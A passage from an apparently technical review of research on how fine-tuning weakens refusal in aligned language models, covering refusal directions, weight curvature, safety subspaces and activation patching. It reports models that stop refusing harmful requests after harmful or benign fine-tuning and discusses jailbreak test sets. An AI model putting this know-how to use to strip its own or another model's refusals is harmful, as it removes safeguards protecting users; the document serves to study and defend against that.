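They also argue that the cone became distorted. In the aligned model, harmful requests activated the cone's four directions about equally. After fine-tuning, one direction had 46% of the activation and the others had 23%, 17% and 14%. They suggest that relying so heavily on one direction makes refusal brittle. However, the distortion result needs checking because two of the supporting figures contradict each other. The largest share for each request reportedly averaged 0.53, and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the activation is spread, reportedly averaged 1.252. With four directions and a largest share of 0.53, the entropy can't exceed about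 1.21.

### Whether refusal moved more than other features

To support their argument against generic forgetting, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri would need the same measurements for a feature unrelated to refusal, but neither their main analysis nor their appendix includes them. The appendix adds more layers, the coordinate shares and different strengths of their proposed defence, RefusalGuard, but the internal measurements are all of the refusal cone. The paper also doesn't give the aligned model's scores on the ordinary tasks before the harmful training, so readers can't calculate how much general ability the model lost alongside refusal.

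For benign fine-tuning, the paper measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether benign data move the cone in the same way. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR between 33% and 40% after LoRA training on GSM8K, MedQA or OpenOrca (a general instruction dataset). These rates depend heavily on the setup. Cao and colleagues found that the same model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after their LoRA training on GSM8K or MedQA.

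Random directions provide a weak baseline. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) calibrates its cosines by noting that two random directions in a residual stream with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular: their cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.020. By similar reasoning, a random change to Llama's 4,096-dimensional state would have an interference score of about

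$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{4096}} \approx 0.03$$

The measured scores of 0.12 and 0.46 are far above 0.03. But states and training updates tend to vary along a limited number of directions rather than randomly, so an unrelated feature might also score well above 0.03.

The training data makes a high score even less surprising. The harmful examples train the model to comply instead of refusing, and the cone's directions control that same choice, so some interference is almost inevitable.

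An alignment of 0.91 means that about 83% of a state's squared length ($0.91^2$) lies within four of the 4,096 dimensions, which is a very large share for refusal alone. The subspace may also contain something common to all prompts, in which case part of the fall in alignment is unrelated to refusal. Measuring the alignment of harmless requests would help settle this.

As a proper control, the researchers could build a four-dimensional subspace for the language or topic of a request and measure its drift at the same layers and checkpoints. A drift of 0.30, close to the refusal cone's 0.31, would suggest general disturbance, while a drift of 0.05 would be strong evidence of specific damage. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the control would move noticeably. Even in models that kept refusing, fine-tuning moved states at the template token by a median of 0.84 times the distance between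 the harmful and harmless averages, and their probe for request length also separated requests less well there.

### Drift during benign fine-tuning

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured how the refusal direction moves during fine-tuning on benign data. The researchers used LoRA to train chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems with worked solutions and 10,000 Alpaca examples, for ten passes through the data. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original.

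The direction moved in all three models, and the largest change came during the first pass. In the Llama models, drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong near the output. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's Llama model drifted most halfway through the layers, so the two studies disagree on where the direction moves most. They used different data and training methods, either of which could explain the disagreement.

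The average ASR rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. These averages cover six test sets, four of which use jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Responses to plain requests changed less. In Llama 3, average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.11 to 2.64 on AdvBench, but from 1.00 to 4.76 on one jailbreak set.

Du and colleagues think that drift is a main cause of the loss of safety. They say it peaks early because the training loss is highest at the start, which produces large weight updates. Large updates would also move many other directions, but the team didn't measure any of them.

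They did go beyond correlation by trying to hold the direction still. They added a penalty whenever training changed a state's projection onto the original refusal direction $r$. In simplified form, the model minimised

$$\text{task loss} + \alpha \sum \left| r^\top h_t - r^\top h_0 \right|$$

where $h_0$ and $h_t$ are the states before and during fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all layers and all tokens in the training answers.

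A light penalty reduced the drift and left reasoning accuracy about the same. After training, the ASR in Llama 2 was 29% with the penalty and 61% without it, and in Qwen2 it was 36% with the penalty and 69% without it. The difference was smaller in Llama 3, where the ASR was 63% with the penalty and 71% without it. These results are better evidence than the drift curves because the researchers intervened, but the penalty may also have limited how much the models changed overall. Kim and colleagues' weight averaging lowered the ASR without targeting a refusal direction. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated direction would show whether the choice of direction matters.

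### When lost refusal changes the measured direction

The refusal direction may also drift because the model refuses less. Before fine-tuning, the difference of means compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. Afterwards, the model answers many of the harmful requests too, so the same calculation no longer compares only refused requests with answered ones.

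Suppose recognising harm adds 1 to a state's first coordinate, and preparing to refuse adds 1 to its second. In the aligned model, the difference between harmful and harmless requests is (1, 1). If the fine-tuned model still recognises harm but no longer prepares to refuse, the difference is (1, 0). The measured direction has turned by 45 degrees, although neither of the underlying directions has moved. A routing failure would produce this pattern. Projections onto the original direction avoid this problem, but it affects the cosines that Du and colleagues report and any drift score that relies on a newly estimated cone.

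Even without fine-tuning, the estimated refusal direction depends heavily on which prompts are compared. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared several estimates with a reference direction that contrasted refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. Directions that contrasted refused harmless prompts with answered harmless ones had an average cosine of only 0.39 with the reference. Even new estimates of the reference contrast averaged 0.70, or an angle of about 46 degrees.

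Other estimates of the refusal direction vary less. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) repeatedly resampled the prompts and found cosines above 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B. Drift studies therefore need to repeat the estimate with different prompts on the model before fine-tuning, to measure how much of the angle comes from the choice of prompts.

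*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) provides evidence that fits the idea that the direction follows behaviour. In five models, harmful fine-tuning on coding tasks reduced the probability of opening with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to at most 0.07. The direction for harmfulness turned by an average of 54.4 degrees. It turned by 20.4 degrees when the training included a defence that reinforces refusals and preserves the aligned model's preferences between answers. This fits the idea because the defence targets what the model writes, and the internal direction also moved less. However, the defence may also have kept the weights closer to their original values, so the result doesn't settle which change came first.

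### How safety training affects concentration

The same amount of drift could do more damage to a model whose refusal depends on one direction than to a model with several. The method of safety training affects this. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three methods on the same pretrained models with matched data: imitation of written answers, imitation that includes reasoning, and preference training. In all three model families, plain imitation and preference training produced refusal directions closer to each other than to the one from imitation with reasoning.

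Which parts of the network influence refusal also depended on both the training method and the original model. In Llama-3.1-8B, plain imitation concentrated much of the influence in attention heads, while preference training spread it across the MLPs. In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs had most of the influence under all three methods.

Developers can also train models to have redundant refusal directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies refusal directions at different stages of training and leaves several of them working in the final model. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models by adding one direction at a time to the states for harmless requests. In each model, four to six directions could each reduce compliance to below 80%, and two or three of those could each reduce it to below 10%. Seven or eight were significantly more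 active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Many of the directions therefore survived later weight updates, but those updates were part of the safety training, not a customer's fine-tuning.

If a model's refusal behavior is spread across several directions, drift measured along only one could overstate the damage, because the others might still produce refusals. Results from a model with refusal concentrated in one direction may therefore not apply to a model like this.

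### The same behaviour with different internal damage

In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had stopped refusing harmful requests in different ways. All of them complied at close to the maximum rate, but their internal states and other abilities differed greatly.

Supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the models' internal states far from the originals and made the models much worse at judging whether a request was harmful. It also damaged their general abilities, with Llama's score on GSM8K falling from 84.6% to 0.7%. Kabir and Tiganj describe this as the most severe catastrophic forgetting in their comparison.

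This result is some evidence against the claim that generic forgetting can't explain the loss of refusal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost refusal in both studies after training on harmful examples, and in this one it also lost much of its general ability. However, its GSM8K performance collapsed so completely that the training probably went well beyond what was needed to stop refusals. Lighter training might have preserved more of the model's general abilities.

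Reinforcement learning left the safety geometry largely in place. Harmful and harmless requests stayed much further apart along the original refusal direction than they did after supervised fine-tuning. The models answered harmful requests even though they still rated those requests as policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Llama scored 81.5% on the GSM8K math benchmark. A model can therefore stop refusing almost completely without the broad internal drift that supervised fine-tuning caused.

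## Finding the change in the weights

Fine-tuning affects a model's internal states only by changing its weights, so researchers have also looked for the damage there. They measure which weight changes affect refusal most and how far fine-tuning moves the weights in those directions.

### The cost of a small weight change

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a formula for how much of a skill a small weight change destroys:

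$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the list of changes to all the model's weights, and $\Delta u$ is the average drop in the log-probability of the skill's ideal answers. For refusal, those answers are refusals of harmful requests. $F$ is the skill's Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the model's answers change when its weights move in each direction:

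$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt that tests the skill, $y$ is an answer sampled from the model itself, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that answer, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights.

Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model already gives the ideal answers. This puts the model at a peak, where the slope is zero, so the loss depends on the square of the change, and a tiny change causes almost no loss. The approximation gets worse as the change gets larger.

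$F$ has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that measures its sharpness. Moving the weights a distance $a$ along one of them raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda a^2$. If a model had two weights and the eigenvalues were 100 and 1, a step of 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.5 in the sharp direction and 0.005 in the flat one.

The formula describes the forgetting of any skill, not just refusal, and elastic weight consolidation, a classic defence against forgetting, relies on the same idea. The claim that fine-tuning targets safety can therefore mean either that safety's $F$ is unusually concentrated in a few sharp directions, or that benign updates move along safety's sharp directions more than along those of other skills.

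Early evidence of concentration came from pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. According to Springer and colleagues, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that changing a specific 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is still about 210 million. Setting a weight to zero can also be a large change, and the formula covers only small ones.

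### How training could bend toward refusal

Benign fine-tuning often weakens refusal, yet if refusal is sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, a random update should barely affect it. Suppose a model has $n$ weights and refusal depends on a subspace with $d$ dimensions. On average, a fraction $d/n$ of a random update's squared length lies in that subspace. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that fraction is one in 8 million.

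Springer and colleagues explain this by following the path that training takes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, $H$ the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move, and $t$ the training time. For idealised gradient descent with very small steps, the weights move by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g + \dots$$

The first term is a straight line, so it never enters the sensitive subspace if $g$ doesn't point into it. The second term bends the path and can point into the subspace even when $g$ doesn't.

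Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose both start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is $-w_1 - w_1w_2$, and refusal depends only on $w_2$, dropping by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w_2^2$. At first, training raises only $w_1$. Once $w_1$ is above zero, raising $w_2$ also reduces the fine-tuning loss, so training raises $w_2$ too. Early on, $w_1 \approx t$ and $w_2 \approx t^2/2$, so refusal drops by about $\lambda t^4/8$. With $\lambda = 8$, the drop is 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.0016 at $t = 0.2$.

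Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by 16. If the task had pushed on $w_2$ from the start, $w_2$ would have grown in proportion to $t$ and the loss in proportion to $t^2$, so doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by 4.

The general result needs three conditions:

- Refusal's sensitivity lies almost entirely in a few sharp directions.
- The first fine-tuning gradient almost misses those directions.
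- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends training into them with at least a certain strength, $\gamma$.

The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable under their theorem only when all three conditions hold. The result depends mostly on the third, which assumes that training turns toward the directions to which refusal is sensitive. Nothing guarantees this for a given model and dataset. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, 54 of 138 benign fine-tunes did not noticeably weaken refusal.

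The proof also has a gap because it ignores the error in the quadratic formula. That error can be proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and the distance grows in proportion to $t$, so the error can grow as $t^3$. Early in training, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$). The $t^4$ law holds in the two-weight example, where the effect of moving $w_2$ is exactly quadratic, but the proof doesn't establish it in general.

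The sensitive directions also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues call the correction for this minor, but in their appendix it grows as $t^2$, as fast as the drift it reduces. The law therefore holds only if $\gamma$ is large enough to outweigh the correction.

They argue that the $t^4$ law explains why refusal seems to collapse suddenly. A threshold can also make the collapse look sudden, as in the earlier bell-curve example, so a sudden collapse is weak evidence for the law.

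### Testing the overlap

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated $F$ for each weight matrix from the gradients on 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, after compressing those gradients to 4,096 random dimensions. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of matrix, as the first condition requires. But 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the estimate would have had low rank for any skill, and they measured no other skill for comparison.

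They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each weight matrix:

$$\text{overlap} = (R\,\Delta w)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta w)$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in the matrix's weights and $R$ is the random compression. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the quadratic formula. A judge model scored the harmfulness of answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

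| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to do damage | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
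| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

*Average harmfulness in Springer and colleagues' experiments.*

With full fine-tuning, the bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the first three datasets scored much lower. The chosen Alpaca examples were an exception, since they made both models much more harmful but their overlap scores were not clearly different from those of the benign data.

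With LoRA, the overlap score did not track harmfulness in the same way. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original $F$ doesn't cover, or that the score misses the bending of the path. Either way, the theory lacks a working measurement for a very common kind of fine-tuning. A possible remedy, described in *SafeAnchor* (2026), is to estimate $F$ for the LoRA parameters themselves and update the sensitive subspace after each round of fine-tuning. The eigenvalues of this $F$ also fell steeply.

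The LoRA results also contradict Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. After LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K, Llama scored 1.10, compared with 1.11 before.

Even the successful predictions have another possible explanation. The overlap score grows with the square of the update's size, so a dataset that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction scores four times as high. The bad-advice datasets may have scored high because they changed the weights more, rather than because they changed them in directions that matter for refusal. Dividing each score by the square of the update's size would distinguish these explanations.

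Springer and colleagues did not test the $t^4$ law directly. They scored models only after training, and they found that calculating $\gamma$ required too much computation. A direct test would record the log-probability of refusals after each of the first few dozen updates. On a log-log plot, the loss would have a slope of 4 if the law holds and 2 if training on the data directly affects refusal.

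### Refusal compared with science questions

Guo and colleagues made the comparison that Springer and colleagues' experiments lack. They estimated $F$ in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. They repeated the measurement after extra training on each skill, and again after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

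| Measurement | Refusal | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of curvature in the sharpest direction | 0.491 | 0.271 |
| Share in the five sharpest directions | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Share in the sharpest direction, second-to-last layer | 0.718 | 0.223 |
| Estimated number of important directions | 8 | 11 |
| Change in last-layer sharpness after Alpaca | 11.2 times | 1.2 times |

*Results from Guo and colleagues. Shares are of the total for the 64 largest eigenvalues. The last row concerns the final weight matrix of the MLP.*

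The first four rows support the idea that refusal is unusually concentrated, although by the fourth the difference is modest. Part of the difference may arise because refusals tend to use the same few phrases, while answers to science questions vary much more. Similar phrasing should produce similar gradients, which concentrate in the same directions. A harmless habit with one fixed answer might therefore look as concentrated as refusal does.

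The extra safety training also reduced refusal's curvature, with the largest eigenvalue falling about a hundredfold across most layers. After the Alpaca training, the curvature fell further in the middle layers but rose in the last layers. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of a routing failure.

Guo and colleagues' results conflict only partly with Springer and colleagues' claim that alignment sits in sharp directions, because curvature can be concentrated in a few directions without being large. If a skill's eigenvalues fall from 100 and 1 to 1 and 0.01, the sharpest direction still has 99% of the curvature, but a given step now does a hundredth of the damage. However, Springer and colleagues' first condition also requires the main directions to be sharp in absolute terms, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that safety training makes them much less sharp.

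The flatter models did not reliably resist fine-tuning better than the originals, although the quadratic formula implies that they should have. After 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's Align-256 copy complied at least as often as the original model. The weights may have moved too far for the formula to apply, or the measured flattening may not have been real.

There is a good reason to suspect the measurement. The true Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the model, but both teams used fixed target answers, a shortcut called the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, showed that this shortcut does not generally capture curvature. Consider a model that chooses between refusing and complying, and gives refusal a probability $p$. With respect to the single number that controls this choice, the two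 quantities are

$$F_{\text{true}} = p(1-p), \qquad F_{\text{empirical}} = (1-p)^2$$

If safety training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, the true value falls about 25-fold, from 0.25 to 0.0099, while the empirical value falls 2,500-fold, from 0.25 to 0.0001. If fine-tuning then lowers $p$ to 0.9, the true value rises about 9-fold and the empirical value rises 100-fold.

Guo and colleagues took their harmful requests and target refusals from the data they had used for the extra safety training. The aligned model had learned to give those refusals a high probability, which by itself would shrink the empirical Fisher. Alpaca training made the refusals less likely, which would make it grow again. The model's accuracy on science questions fell much less, so the empirical Fisher for those questions should have grown less too. The contrast between 11.2 and 1.2 may therefore partly reflect the difference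 in behaviour, and the sharpening could be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause. This explanation doesn't account for why the sharpness rose only in the last layers, so the location is still informative. Repeating the measurement with answers drawn from the model would help test the explanation.

Guo and colleagues also manipulated curvature by fine-tuning with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which steers training toward flat regions. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Qwen's Align-256 copy had an ASR of 18.7% with ASAM and 72.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, while Llama's had 77.6% and 85.7%. Both models also kept more general knowledge with ASAM, so it may have reduced the overall disturbance without protecting refusal in particular.

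### Four attempts to isolate safety

Several defences assume that safety occupies its own subspace and that training can avoid it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no such subspace in the five Llama and Qwen models they tested.

They began with the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its pretrained version. For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most, and took these as the candidate safety subspace. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they built a second candidate by training the pretrained models only on safe answers from BeaverTails.

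The first experiment used models fine-tuned on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each weight change inside the candidate subspace. The subspace captured about the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematical one, and no more than a random subspace of equal size did. A subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful update. But the captured part improved mathematics more than an equally large random part did, and it also made models trained on harmful data more harmful.

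The second experiment tested whether deleting the candidate subspace could filter out harmful training. The researchers trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the weight change inside that subspace. A useful filter would have reduced harmfulness while preserving mathematical accuracy, but both fell together as more was deleted. Deleting the candidate subspace lowered accuracy more than deleting random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster.

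A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else, so the third experiment compared the main directions of different updates with each other. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold perpendicular directions for two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_1^\top Q_2$. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Alignment and harmful training have opposite effects on safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues expected these two updates to share the most directions. Instead, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. In the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update also overlapped most with mathematics.

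The fourth experiment applied the same measure to the models' internal states. The team ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models. The states from the two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the states from the mathematics prompts.

These results are strong evidence against filters based on the largest weight changes, but weaker evidence against a sensitive Fisher subspace, because the directions in which weights move most may not be the ones where refusal is most sensitive. Suppose alignment moves the weights 10 units in a direction with sharpness 0.01 and 1 unit in a direction with sharpness 100. Ponkshe and colleagues' method ranks the first direction higher, but undoing the first movement raises the loss by only 0.5, while undoing the second raises it by 50. The updates from mathematics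 and harmful data may also have overlapped because both came from imitation training on the same starting model.

Their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable is also stronger than the fourth experiment supports. Suppose the states for harmful prompts are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and those for harmless prompts are (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). Both pairs span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. Frozen probes can therefore detect harmfulness well even if harmful and harmless prompts activate largely the same directions. Separating the two in a model's states is a different problem from removing one without affecting the other.

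Yang, Zhang and colleagues report in *AsFT* that weight changes perpendicular to the difference between aligned and unaligned models quickly damage safety. If so, a filter that deletes only the part of an update along that difference keeps the part that can do the most harm.

### Neurons that serve both safety and reasoning

Neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, show a similar mixture of functions. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues compared neuron activity for harmful requests with activity for paraphrases that made the model's refusal more explicit. They selected the neurons most associated with refusal and set them to zero. On average, the rate of harmful answers rose by 13.26%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. Mathematical accuracy fell by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% when they zeroed random neurons.

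The neurons therefore matter for refusal but are not used only for it. If mathematics training changes them to improve reasoning, it may weaken refusal as a side effect. To isolate the role of reasoning, the team also trained models on the same mathematical text but asked them only to copy parts of it. Training on copying hardly changed harmful answers (−0.05%), whereas training with reasoning raised them by 5.27%.

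They also devised a score for this entanglement, which is high when a group of neurons becomes less active on safety prompts and more active on mathematics. Across checkpoints from four models, the score for safety neurons had an average correlation of 0.65 with the rise in harmful answers, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. The correlation for safety neurons ranged from 0.89 in Qwen3-4B to 0.30 in Phi-3.5-Mini, and in OLMo2-1B the correlation for random neurons was almost as strong as for safety neurons. They describe the sample for only one model, where the correlation was based on eight checkpoints.

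Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found the effect less general. They trained models on 10,000 reasoning examples and looked for cases where safety worsened while reasoning held steady or improved. Only Qwen2.5-3B and 7B met this test, with harmful answers rising from 10.0% to 20.3% and from 13.3% to 25.3%, respectively. Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B did not. Some of these failed the test because their reasoning got worse, so their safety may also have worsened.

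In the two affected models, Zhu and colleagues compared a reasoning direction in the internal states, which separates correct from incorrect reasoning, with a safety direction, which separates refusal from compliance. In the middle and deep layers, these directions were slightly opposed, with an average cosine of about −0.13. Improving reasoning would therefore push slightly against refusal, but less than 2% of the squared length of a move along the reasoning direction lies along the safety direction ($0.13^2 \approx 0.017$). The 7B model's states did move away from refusal in the layers the team examined. In the 3B model, the movements in different layers nearly cancelled out, although its safety worsened by a similar amount. The opposing directions therefore explain at most part of the decline in safety.

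Zhu and colleagues also compared how much each layer's states changed on harmful and on harmless prompts, a control that many drift studies lack. In the 7B model, the change was 25% to 50% greater for harmful prompts in layers 15 to 19 of 28, but smaller for harmful prompts in the last layers. Guo and colleagues found the sharpening in the last layers of Llama, so the location of the damage may depend on the model, the data or the measurement.

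### Drifting back toward earlier training

Another possibility is that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its state before safety training, whatever the new data contain. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes experiments on this "rebound". The researchers trained pretrained models toward a target behaviour, such as safety, then trained them on opposite or unrelated data. The models returned quickly to their earlier performance, however long the first stage had lasted. The rebound after unrelated data is stronger evidence for this pull, because opposite data train directly against the new behaviour.

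In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) suggest that the long early phases of training establish a model's dominant behaviour, and that alignment moves it only a short way from there. They used a model's training history to define a "reversion direction" that points back toward the earlier behaviour, then measured how the model's internal states drifted during harmless fine-tuning. The cosine between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 after twenty.

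All 24 measurements were higher than 99% of those expected for random directions, but random directions are as weak a baseline here as they were for the refusal cone. Poppi and Lukas got better evidence by intervening. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmfulness after 100 updates was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss of performance on the new task.

The blocked models moved somewhat opposite to that direction: their final drift had a cosine of −0.21 with it. This movement may itself have made them safer. Poppi and Lukas don't claim to have found a unique safety direction, and their explanation covers other recently learned behaviour as well as refusal, so it is closer to forgetting than to damage specific to safety. If it is right, blocking the same direction should also preserve a harmless habit that the model learned alongside refusal.

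## Testing causes by patching activations and restoring refusal

Most of the internal evidence so far is correlational. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so the changes at the template token, in the refusal directions and in the last layers might have caused the loss of refusal, resulted from it or accompanied it. Researchers can learn more about the cause by changing one thing in a fine-tuned model and checking whether it refuses again. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. In recovery experiments, they give the fine-tuned model a few safety examples, or the opening words of a refusal, and measure how much refusal returns.

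### Refusal and compliance through the layers

Guo and colleagues first looked for the layers where refusal loses out. They compared their Align-10k model with the same model after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and read both at the position where the model chooses the first word of its answer. At each layer $\ell$, they converted the residual stream $h_\ell$ into next-token scores, as Weng and colleagues did, with a technique called the logit lens:

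$$z_\ell = W_U\,\text{RMSNorm}(h_\ell)$$

RMSNorm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally produces the scores after the last layer. The refusal-compliance margin is then

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_{\ell,t} \;-\; \max_{t \in C} z_{\ell,t}$$

where $R$ is a set of tokens that begin refusals and $C$ is a set that begin compliant answers. If the best refusal token scores 12 and the best compliance token scores 10, the margin is 2 and the model leans toward refusing.

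In the aligned model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so on average refusal never overtook compliance. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning but compliance overrides it.

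A rising refusal score is weak evidence by itself that the model still responds to harm. The model's probabilities depend only on differences between tokens' scores, so raising every score by 5 would leave the probabilities unchanged. The curves also cover only harmful requests. If the refusal score rose just as much for a question about baking, the rise would reflect how scores develop in general, not a surviving response to harm. Weng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

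### What the final-layer patch can show

To test causes, Guo and colleagues ran the same harmful request through both models. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's state at the first-word position with the aligned model's, then let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured how much of the difference between the models the patch carried over:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{\bar m^{(\ell)} - \bar m^{\text{target}}}{\bar m^{\text{donor}} - \bar m^{\text{target}}}$$

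The target model receives the state, the donor model supplies it, and each $\bar m$ is a final margin averaged over requests. Suppose the aligned model's margin is 6 and a patch raises the fine-tuned model's margin from −4 to 1. The patch closes 5 of the 10 points between them, so the effect is 0.5.

Patching had a larger effect at deeper layers. At the final layer, the patch restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin, and the reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one, made the margin negative. Guo and colleagues take this as proof that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the lost refusals.

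The 96.9% can't support that conclusion, because the method almost guarantees a figure this high. After the last layer, only the rescaling and the matrix $W_U$ are needed to turn the state into token scores. If fine-tuning had left those two untouched, the effect would be exactly 100%, even if all the damage were in layer 5. The shortfall is only 3.1%, so fine-tuning did little of its damage in the rescaling or in $W_U$.

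The earlier part of the curve is more informative. Suppose a patch just before the last layer restored 50% of the margin and a patch just after it restored 97%. The last layer would then be undoing much of the repair, which would be evidence that the layer is at fault. But this could happen either because the layer's own weights changed or because its attention brought in damaged information from unpatched tokens.

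The second possibility can make damage in early layers appear to be in later ones. If fine-tuning alters the state of the request token in layer 5, and attention copies the altered information to the first-word position in layer 20, then a patch at the first-word position in layer 10 would do little to restore refusal, because the information has not reached that position yet. A patch there in layer 25 would restore it. The curve would therefore rise in the second half of the network, even though the damage was near the bottom.

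Lee and colleagues patched every token of the prompt and of the answer as the model generated it. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned when they patched a layer near the middle of the network. The two results can both be right because the experiments differed. Patching all tokens removes all the damage up to that layer, so the later layers receive undamaged input, and it keeps correcting the model after the first word of the answer. Lee and colleagues also counted refusals in whole answers, which can switch abruptly from few to many, whereas the margin changes gradually. Their models had been trained on harmful examples using LoRA, while Guo and colleagues' had been trained on benign data with every weight free to change.

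The mid-network result makes it harder to argue that the break is near the output. In Lee and colleagues' models, the upper half of the network still turned a clean state into a refusal, even though its own weights had changed. If the same patch worked on a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, damage to the last few layers could not by itself explain the lost refusals. Copying weights instead of states would test Guo and colleagues' claim more directly. If copying the aligned model's last MLPs into the fine-tuned model restored refusal, and copying its middle MLPs did not, that would be strong evidence that the damage is in the late layers.

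The choice of measure matters too, because a model can open with "I" or "Sorry" and still go on to help. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patches single layers between a pretrained model and a preference-trained one, and scores the result on complete answers. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it tracks

$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

The same measure, with a refusal as $y^+$ and a harmful answer as $y^-$, would show whether a patch restores more than the refusal's first word.

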